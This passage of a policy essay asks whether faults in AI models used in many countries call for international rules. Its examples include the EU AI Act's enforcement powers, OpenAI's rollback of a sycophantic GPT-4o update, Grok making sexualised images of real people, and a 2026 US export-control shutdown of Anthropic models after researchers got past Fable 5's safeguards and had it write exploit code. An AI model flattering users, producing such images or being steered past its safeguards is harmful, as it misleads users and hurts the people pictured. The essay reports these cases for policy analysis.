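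Moravcsik compares three explanations for why a government would agree to this. Powerful democracies may have pressed others to join, governments may have come to share a moral norm, or a government may want to *lock in* its policy by using an outside court to restrain whoever holds power later. To test these explanations, he looked at what each government wanted when negotiating the convention in 1949 and 1950, in particular whether it wanted the court's authority to be compulsory and individuals to have a right to complain.

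New democracies, which had the most reason to fear a return to dictatorship, were the strongest supporters of binding rules. Established democracies sided with dictatorships against binding enforcement. This fits the lock-in explanation much better than the other two, which both predict that established democracies would lead.

Lock-in less clearly explains treaties outside Europe. Simmons, in *Why Commit*, used worldwide data on six core UN human rights treaties and found little sign of lock-in, though she still finds it persuasive for the European system. Her strongest evidence was for socialisation, in which governments take on norms from outside. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* objects that earlier tests of lock-in, including Moravcsik's, looked at decisions that did not necessarily give an institution real authority. The objection seems weaker against Moravcsik's test, since a compulsory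 court open to individuals would have considerable authority.

Whatever their reasons, states sometimes bind themselves even when little harm crosses borders, so interdependence is not strictly necessary for a treaty. (Even the European case involved some interdependence, because many people after 1945 saw dictatorship as a cause of war.) It is harder to say whether the same motives would lead states to agree on a treaty about faulty AI models, and whether that treaty would do any good.

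Sympathy between countries adds little to the case for a treaty. Suppose A cares about B and gives B's gains and losses half the weight of its own. If blocking the chatbot saves 8 in B, B already blocks it. If it saves only 4, blocking would leave B worse off, so A has no reason to want it. A might offer to pay for tests or doctors in B, but it would not ask for a treaty that made B worse off.

This changes if B's government does not count all the harm to its own people. Suppose that blocking the chatbot would prevent 8 of harm at a cost of 6, but half of that harm falls on a minority that the government ignores. The government counts only 4 of harm prevented, so it does not block the chatbot, although the country as a whole would gain 2 if it did. Outsiders who care about that minority then have a reason to want a binding rule. Human rights treaties address this kind of failure, where a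 government cannot be trusted to protect everyone under its power.

A government might also want a treaty to lock in its policy, for instance if it expected its successor to give in to lobbying by AI companies. But the same reasoning would apply to food safety or building standards, and it would apply even if no other country used the chatbot, so it doesn't depend on parallel harm. A government can also often protect a policy at home by handing it to an independent regulator, without accepting the authority of a foreign court. Governments in established democracies would probably do this, because they have less to fear from their successors.

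Shared norms may be enough to get countries to sign a treaty, but signing does not guarantee results. Posner cites studies in which countries that ratified human rights treaties improved little or not at all, except perhaps some democracies, though he acknowledges that the studies are controversial. According to a Democracy Journal review of his later work, he overlooks most of the important action, which takes place between governments and people within their own countries. If so, a treaty on parallel harm would depend less on governments policing one another than on whether injured users could invoke it against their own governments. A minority whose government ignores the chatbot's errors would be helped more by a right to complain to an independent body than by a promise among sixty health ministries.

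## Can each country deal with a failing model on its own?

In the two-state example, each government could only block the chatbot or leave it alone. Real governments can also fine the provider, order it to change or recall the model, or let injured people sue. Some of these powers work in days, others take years, and a few also protect people in other countries.

### Ordering a change

The European Union's AI Act has rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind the main chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's *Article 93* sets out its power to intervene. The Commission may ask a provider to meet its basic duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation. If an evaluation of the model has raised serious concern about a "systemic risk" to the EU as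 a whole, the Commission may ask the provider to reduce that risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A large package of amendments to the Act left this article unchanged. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Bad medical advice from a popular chatbot might count as a systemic risk, because the Act's definition includes harm to public health that can spread at scale. But the AI Office would probably try several other measures before asking for a recall. It begins with technical talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the "first tool of choice". If the talks fail, it can demand documents and test the model. It can also open a formal dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments that the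 Commission then makes binding. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so it is too early to tell how well they work.

The EU is also an awkward example of a country acting alone. No single member state can use Article 93, because all 27 have given that power to a common body, which they could do only because treaties already bound them together. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the package of amendments, goes further by making the AI Office the only body that enforces the Act against providers of AI built into very large online platforms. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, but may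 wait up to four months to hear whether it will. The EU still behaves much like one very large user state towards the rest of the world.

### Blocks and fines

A government can block a service without the provider's help by telling internet companies to stop connecting people to it. Some governments can do this within days, but Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has to persuade a court to order a block, and can do so only in the most serious cases of continuing breaches. Ofcom (2026) said it was unlikely to take this step routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. A British court can also order payment companies and advertisers to stop working with a platform, which hurts the company without cutting off its users.

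Fines leave the service running and give the provider a reason to repair it. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the maximum is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Basing the fine on worldwide revenue gives a medium-sized country much more influence than its market would. If a provider earns 4 percent of its revenue in Britain, a fine of 10 percent would equal two and a half years of its British revenue. The provider might prefer to leave the country, which would end any parallel harm there as surely as a repair would, but would also take away a useful service.

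Fines can be slow. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users. X asked a court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the American government applied to support X in that case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A patient with asthma can't wait for a process like this. But the threat of a fine can work much sooner if the company believes it.

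### Liability claims

Injured people can also sue, and in the EU this is about to become easier. The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It extends to AI and other software and allows claims for psychological harm, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. A company may have to disclose evidence, and a court may presume some of what claimants would otherwise have to prove. This could matter a great deal to a patient who cannot examine the model that gave the bad advice.

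The revised EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states have to pass by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* traces that date to a recent correction of the text. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that in June, six months before the deadline, only about a third of member states had published draft bills. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Models released earlier stay under the old rules, although a large enough update may count as a new product.

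Patients can bring liability claims even if no government has noticed the fault. But a claim compensates them only after they have been hurt, and a court in one country does not decide claims for patients in the other fifty-nine. The provider has a reason to repair the model for everyone if it expects enough claims from enough countries.

### A recall that no government ordered

In April 2025, OpenAI recalled a faulty update worldwide without an order from any government. The update had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It could also encourage anger or rash decisions. OpenAI says that it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and that by Sunday its staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday they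 began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A gradual release gives little protection against flattery, because people rarely complain about it.

Users in Lagos and Lima got the old model back without either government acting, and a treaty could hardly have made that happen faster. But OpenAI had its own reasons to act, since users were complaining in public and it had an earlier version ready to restore. The company also decided by itself when the fault was serious enough to act on. The asthma advice is a harder case because it attracts less attention and there may be no earlier version without the error.

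### Models that nobody can recall

None of this would have worked for an open-weight model, because existing copies stay in use. Most of the government powers are also weaker against such a model.

| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Order to change | The provider can repair it for every user at once | The provider can repair only the version it offers from then on |
| Block | Cuts off most users in the country | Prevents some downloads but leaves existing copies |
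| Fine | Gives the provider a reason to repair the fault | May discourage careless releases, but cannot repair old copies |
| Recall | Can end use everywhere or in one country | Ends only further supply |
| Liability claim | Usually against the provider | Often against whoever runs the copy or builds it into a product |

The Digital Omnibus allows for this difference in its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. If someone gets round a system's safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the text mentions open-source releases as an example. A provider is responsible only for results that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification". So if somebody retrains an open-weight image model to remove its safeguards, whoever offers the altered version has broken the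 ban, but the original provider probably has not.

That leaves each country to pursue many small operators instead of one large company. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes research that found nine of the ten leading websites for undressing people in photographs still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had received over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU. One afternoon is too short to test a law, but such a site can run an open-weight model on its own servers, and it may have no office in Europe and little money there to seize.

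### The Grok images

The chatbot Grok is a hosted model, so its developer, then called xAI, could have changed it as quickly as OpenAI changed GPT-4o. Elon Musk controls both the developer and X, where Grok has an account. In late December 2025, large numbers of users gave Grok photographs of real people and told it to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results on X. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to make fully nude images but would show people in revealing clothes.

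Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made vary widely. The same article cites an analysis that found up to 6,700 an hour over one day in late December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million in 11 days, as reported in Particle News' *EU Opens Formal DSA Probe Into X's Grok Over Sexualized Deepfakes*. That averages more than 11,000 an hour, well above the other analysis's peak. The two probably differ in which images they counted as sexualised or how they found them, so only the rough scale is certain. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) cites the same group's figure of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images.

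The research group AI Forensics studied the images in posts from 25 December to 1 January, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53 percent of the images. Of these people, 81 percent appeared to be women and 2 percent appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate the ages, so the 2 percent figure is less reliable than a count by trained people would be.

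This was a common-mode failure in a safeguard, since users could exploit the same gap wherever they lived. But unlike OpenAI, which had a mistake to undo, xAI had released a product with weak limits on purpose. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. X had to report the risks of its service to the EU every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images as low risk. When journalists asked about the problem, xAI at first replied only "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

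### How governments responded

Governments acted separately, most of them within about two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain its safeguards |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia becomes the first country to block Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
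| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation, and X announces new restrictions |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation into X and xAI |
| 23 February | 61 data protection authorities issue a joint statement |

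X's first step, on 9 January, achieved little. People could still get similar images in other ways, including through Grok's own website, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and the Philippines said it was preparing to do the same. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within a few weeks, after X promised them further safeguards.

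India's technology ministry told X to remove unlawful images and punish the users responsible. It also ordered a review of Grok's technology and management, with a report to the government. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop Grok from producing sexualised content or face legal action, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. French authorities widened an existing investigation and later raided X's offices in Paris. California's attorney general followed his announcement with a letter ordering xAI to stop.

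The European Commission first ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, then opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that officials will examine whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform and sent the Commission a report on them beforehand. A breach could cost X up to 6 percent of its annual revenue.

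### What X changed on 14 January

X announced two restrictions, which news reports often treated as one. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes both. The first stopped the Grok account from *editing* images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It applied to all users, including paying ones, and X did not limit it to particular countries. The second, a geoblock, stopped users from *generating* images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, through the Grok account or Grok inside X, but only in places where such images are illegal.

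A model can edit a photograph of anyone whose picture is online, but to generate a recognisable person from a written description alone, it must have learned what that person looks like. The geoblocked function, generation, was therefore mainly a danger to famous people, while the worldwide restriction covered editing, which threatened everyone else.

The restriction had large gaps. The next morning, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images with a separate "Edit image" button on X and on Grok's own website and app. A free account based in California could still generate images of people in bikinis. X had promised to restrict "the Grok account", and these routes did not go through that account.

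### Where the investigations and laws stand

Ofcom's investigation was still open on 14 October 2026, nine months after it began, with no provisional decision. By then Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. It had dropped questions about children's access to pornography after X closed a gap in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports. The Commission's investigation also had no outcome when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. She asks what regulators can hope to achieve in disputed cases if they cannot act firmly on child abuse images, where the law is clearest.

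The Online Safety Act also left a gap in British law, because it mostly covers content that users share with one another or find through a search. When someone makes an image with the standalone Grok service and does not share it there, Ofcom generally can't act unless the image is pornographic, and even then it can only require age checks. So Ofcom could investigate X for spreading the images but could not investigate xAI for letting people create illegal ones on Grok's own site. Parliament separately closed part of this gap. Since 6 February 2026, it has been illegal in Britain to create an intimate image of another person without consent, or to ask for one. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

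The EU's new ban is broader because it applies to the companies that offer the tools as well as to the people who use them. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for making such images, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it.

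But the ban might not have covered most of what Grok did. It applies to realistic images of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit acts, and to child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus expressly excludes realistic, partly nude images where the intimate parts are covered. So a picture that puts an adult stranger in an ordinary bikini appears to fall outside the ban, although data protection or national criminal law may still forbid it. X's geoblock applies only where the images are illegal, so the limits of the ban could affect what X blocks.

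Enforcement may also be uneven. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). These gaps should make little difference to Grok on X, because the AI Office is responsible for AI built into the largest platforms. They could matter more for small websites, where a shutdown depends on a national authority.

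The broadest international response was the joint statement of 23 February. In it, data protection authorities called on companies to build in strong safeguards, be open about what their systems do, give people an effective way to protect themselves, and address the particular risks to children. The authorities also aimed to share information about their approaches, which may help the next time a regulator needs to know what others have found. *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, from the board of EU data protection authorities (EDPB), acknowledges that legal requirements differ between countries. The joint statement created no new duties, and it came 40 days after X announced its restrictions, so it cannot have caused them.

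### Why a block could not fully protect anyone

If a student in Jakarta has a photograph of herself on a public web page, a classmate could use Grok to turn it into a fake nude image, and so could a stranger in California. Blocking Grok in Indonesia stops the classmate, unless he knows how to disguise his location, but it doesn't stop the stranger. By the test for sorting cases, the harm from the classmate is parallel harm, while the harm from the stranger is spillover because it would happen even if nobody in Indonesia used Grok.

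Suppose users in Indonesia make 80 of every 100 such images of Indonesians, and a quarter of those users get around the block. The block then prevents 60 images and leaves 40, half of which come from abroad. Nobody has measured the real proportions. Private people are probably most at risk from someone who knows them, so most of the harm to them would be domestic. Public figures attract attention from around the world. They appeared in 6 percent of the images in the AI Forensics study, which identified more than 350 public figures, about a third of them political.

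If a country blocks Grok but leaves X open, its residents can still come across images made elsewhere, including images of themselves. Britain deals with part of this problem by requiring X to keep illegal images away from users in Britain, but this does little for a British woman whose picture is circulating among users in other countries. Britain also cannot easily enforce its offence of creating such images against someone who lives abroad and may be breaking no law there.

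X's geoblock has the same weakness because it depends on where the user is. A politician in a country that forbids these images gets no protection from users in countries that allow them. Only the restriction on editing, which X applied everywhere, could protect people from users abroad. Each country that stopped its own users also protected people elsewhere, so *s*, the harm that one country's action prevents abroad, was greater than zero with Grok.

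### Did separate national pressure work?

Just Security sees the episode as a failure of coordination. It argues that nobody effectively stopped the images and that no country could have done so alone. Indonesia's ban applied only in Indonesia, Ofcom's powers applied only in the UK, and xAI did the minimum that each country's law required. Just Security proposes agreements that would oblige governments to notify one another of AI incidents and respond to them.

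The dates suggest that X did more than the minimum in each country. It announced a worldwide restriction on editing nine days after Ofcom first contacted it and four days after the first national block. No treaty required this, and no regulator had yet reached a decision. Just Security, which argues otherwise, mentions only the geoblock, the part of the announcement that fits its argument.

Governments were threatening X with fines, prosecutions and the loss of whole markets, and this probably played some part in the change. The order of events does not prove that they caused it, since X was also facing public anger and American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove its app from their stores. Which governments mattered is much less clear. California, which is part of the home state, announced its investigation on the same day as X's restrictions. The episode therefore does not show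 that user states could have achieved the same result by themselves, let alone that Indonesia or Malaysia could have done so alone.

Just Security also calls this an easy case because child sexual abuse material is not protected speech anywhere, but that reasoning applies only to the worst images. Most seem to have shown adults in revealing clothes, and the EU left many such pictures out of its own ban when it could have included them. Governments that disagree about which images should be illegal would struggle to write a treaty against them. Faster warnings would not have helped much either, since the images were appearing on a public website and the press was reporting on them. Regulators knew within days but had no quick way to make X stop.

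Just Security's argument is stronger on the problems that remained afterwards. Tests by the Associated Press showed that people could still make the images, and under the geoblock, what users could do to people elsewhere still depended on the law in the users' own country. The delay was harmful too. If the estimate of three million images in 11 days is roughly right, users were making more than a quarter of a million a day while each government worked through its own procedures. Pressure from countries acting separately probably did change the product within weeks, but it gave no country control over what people abroad could do to its residents.

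## What happens when the developer's home state acts for everyone?

Indonesia could stop its residents from using Grok, but it had no authority over the company that ran the servers. The United States, as the provider's home state, is much better placed to order a change that reaches every user. How willing it is depends largely on whom the fault hurts.

### What the home state stands to gain

When harm crosses a border, the home state may profit from the activity that causes it. Canada benefited from the smelter at Trail, and if we count only the damage before the tribunal, the harm that Canada could prevent at home (*h*) was zero. Canada would therefore have lost by cleaning up the smelter on its own, however little the work cost.

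Parallel harm is different because people in the home state use the product too. Suppose a faulty chatbot does 8 units of harm in each of sixty countries, including the home state. A repair would place a burden of 5 units on the home state, counting the provider's expense and any loss of usefulness to people at home. The home state would still gain 3 units overall, so it has reason to order the repair. The same repair prevents 8 units of harm in each of the other 59 countries, or 472 in total, without their governments having to ask, which is what Keohane calls harmony.

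But if the repair cost 20, the home state would lose 12 by ordering it, even though the sixty countries together would gain 460. A recall also costs the home state more than a ban costs a user state. If Norway bans a foreign chatbot, Norwegians lose a useful service. A home state that orders a worldwide recall loses that service too, along with some of the taxes, wages and profits from selling the chatbot abroad. So we should expect a home state to act readily when a fault is dangerous to its own people and cheap to repair, and to hesitate over a long recall.

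### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, a US government order led to the shutdown of two hosted models in every country. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters to block dangerous requests, including those for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

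The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter imposed *export controls*, which required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

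The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A geoblock would not have been enough, because the order depended on users' citizenship, not their location. That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

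Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the filter stops it in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for more than 100 American organisations, including federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Its users in every country got the new filter and its extra refusals, regardless of how their own governments judged the risk.

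### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other "countries of concern" might use or obtain the models. The government also feared that the models would help people carry out cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Some reports described a more specific worry about a group linked to China, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that these came from anonymous sources.

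Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the weaknesses in the demonstration the company had seen as minor and already known, and argued that recalling a model over such a narrow finding would stop nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own less capable models.

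Anthropic was judging its own product and had a lot of money at stake, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did little to keep these particular abilities from a foreign intelligence service, which could have used one of the other models.

The government's best reply is that a way past Fable 5's filters may have been a greater danger than the weaknesses described in the report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so bypassing the filters might expose the much stronger hacking abilities that they block. Anthropic says this technique did not expose any of those abilities, but a later one might have.

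The matter is hard to settle because the government has published little of its evidence. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether models that remained available, including open-weight ones, could do the same things.

At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said that the order reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he was asked whether his bureau had done this analysis and pointed instead to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This makes the missing evidence more important, though it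 doesn't prove that the order was a mistake, because a strong safeguard can still have a gap.

### Was this parallel harm?

No widespread harm to users had occurred before the shutdown. Anthropic said it had received no reports of a way past the safeguards that had led to a harmful result. The government acted because it feared future spillover. If a foreign intelligence service used Fable 5 to break into an American hospital's network, patients there would suffer even if nobody in the United States had ever used the model. The harm at Trail left the country where the smelter was, but in this case the provider's home state expected to be among the victims, which gave it a strong reason to act.

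The terms of the order support the same conclusion, because a government worried about harm to its own users would hardly ban only foreigners from using the product. A similar order against the chatbot that gave bad asthma advice would have protected patients in Kenya and Norway but left most American patients exposed. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

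The episode therefore shows that a home state can get a hosted model switched off worldwide within hours and that one repair can then reach every country, but it is not evidence that parallel harm would lead a home state to do either.

The same legal powers might not be available. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security, and the other allows the department to require a licence when foreign military intelligence might obtain a product. Neither seems to cover a chatbot that underestimates asthma.

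This use of the powers was new, even against hacking. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export control bureau had treated remote access to software as not being an export, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence rule that covered all foreigners worldwide on these grounds. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and fair process set out in law.

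The shutdown also caused some parallel harm. A bank in Paris that had started to use Fable 5 lost it at the same moment as a bank in Texas. The harm was probably small because the model was three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. But user states depend on the home state's decisions much as they depend on the provider's servers, so a bad decision can affect all of them at once.

### How the allies reacted

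Three days after the order, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, began a summit in Evian, France. The six members other than the United States mostly asked for access. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that they were "quite annoyed and upset" that the United States was treating foreign users differently.

The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, keep using advanced American models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that this would be good for the United States too, because nobody would buy American AI that might be switched off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The European Commission accepted that powerful models could justify restrictions but said that these should not discriminate against trusted partners (Bertuzzi,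 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). After the controls ended, the Commission still hoped to get access to Mythos through Project Glasswing.

The allies wanted to keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they objected to a foreign government's power to take them away. Hardly any of this was about protecting people from a faulty model. An agreement that met the allies' demand would limit what the home state could withhold, rather like a trade treaty. What a French bank can use does depend on what the US government allows, but this interdependence would exist even if the models had no faults.

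G7 leaders agreed to share data and "impartial evaluations" of AI models and to develop common standards for assessing them, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how the most advanced models could affect financial stability. These commitments don't give the other six members a say in when the United States may restrict a model.

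Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, came closer to asking for shared control. He told Axios, in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), that partners should have a place in the process, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

Governments moved fastest on building or buying alternatives. Four days after the order, France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool from the French company Mistral. Bergen and Nussbaum's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* reports that he said France could not rely on the goodwill of partners able to cut off access. The Canadian AI company Cohere reported a "huge" amount of new interest from customers.

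Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson. He said that nobody had done anything wrong so far, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Earlier in the year, he had proposed that medium-sized powers share computing resources and use their companies' place in the AI supply chain to bargain. By November, Canada had given up on a comprehensive AI law and was combining its own AI capacity with narrower laws and coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

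*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) considers four possible futures, which differ in how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap ones. Control over something the American AI industry needs would be useful to a country in nearly all of them. It would be most useful if progress is fast and the gap is wide, because the United States would then have the most reason to keep its best models to itself. Such control could secure access to those models without a treaty, but only for the few countries that have it.

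The allies kept cooperating with the United States, however. In late June, while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. They were trying both to keep their access and to reduce their dependence.

A country with its own AI provider is that provider's home state and may be able to order repairs itself. France, for example, might be able to order Mistral to fix a model that gave bad medical advice. For a Belgian patient using the same model, the home state would still be foreign, though bound by the same EU rules as Belgium.

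### Faults that mostly hurt foreigners

The home state's self-interest protects people abroad only if its own people suffer from the same fault. Many faults do more harm in some countries than in others, for example when a model is less safe in some languages. Suppose a fault does 10 of harm in each of five countries where most people speak Somali, and only 1 in the home state, where few do. If a repair costs 5, the home state would lose 4 by ordering it, although the six countries together would gain 46. The harm is still parallel, but the home state has almost as little reason to act as Canada had at Trail.

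The home state may also not hear about such a fault. Injured patients abroad would complain to their own doctors and governments, and they cannot vote in the home state. Its officials would have to look for a problem that barely affects the people they answer to.

A home state arguably still has a reason to keep foreign customers safe, because it wants its companies to sell abroad. The US government, for example, has said that it wants American AI to be the world's "gold standard". That incentive is weaker where customers are few or poor, or where they can't tell that the advice is bad. Chatham House (2026) also finds that the United States and China, the two most important home states, both put national advantage ahead of cooperation.

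### Other states have no say

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the US government on procedures for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said he could bring the restrictions back if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

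Anthropic published its own list of four commitments, some of which continued earlier work:

- The US government will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that it can test both before a wide release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious ways past its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
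- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

All four commitments are to one government. People elsewhere may benefit if American testers find a fault before release, but their own governments gain no right to see the results or ask for a test. The early access also concerns national security, so it might well miss a model that gives bad advice about asthma. Anthropic hopes the arrangement could become the start of "a template for effective global coordination", but other governments would first need to take part.

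The US government can also influence releases without a formal order. In June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request. By July, companies needed government approval for their lists of partners, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

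Anthropic had particular reason to stay on good terms with the government because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about another shutdown. Few user states could put that much pressure on an American provider.

Britain is a close American ally, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. But in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more practical reason, to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

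The US government had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British testers could again see American models before release, but only because the US government had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was by then preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

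## What can turn parallel harm into a reason for joint rules?

Parallel harm can become a reason for joint rules when what one government does changes the results for others. This can happen when governments test models, warn one another, put pressure on providers or compete for investment. If they could do nothing about a faulty chatbot except block it, parallel harm would give them little to negotiate about.

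An agreement needs to be binding only if its members would gain by breaking it. A government that has agreed to share warnings usually has no reason to stop, but one that has agreed to strict rules may be tempted to relax them to attract investment away from its neighbours.

| How states depend on one another | Weakest agreement that would help | Does it have to be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| One state's tests can benefit all | A few states share the cost | Only for long-term funding |
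| The first state to see a fault can warn the others | Information exchange | No |
| A provider can ignore one small state more easily than several | A joint threat to block the model | Yes |
| Strict rules may cost a state investment or trade | A mutual promise to keep the rules, or a promise by the home state not to retaliate | Yes |
| Different national rules raise providers' costs | Common standard | No |
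| States hit together cannot help one another | A plan made in advance | Only if states promise scarce help |

### Paying for tests

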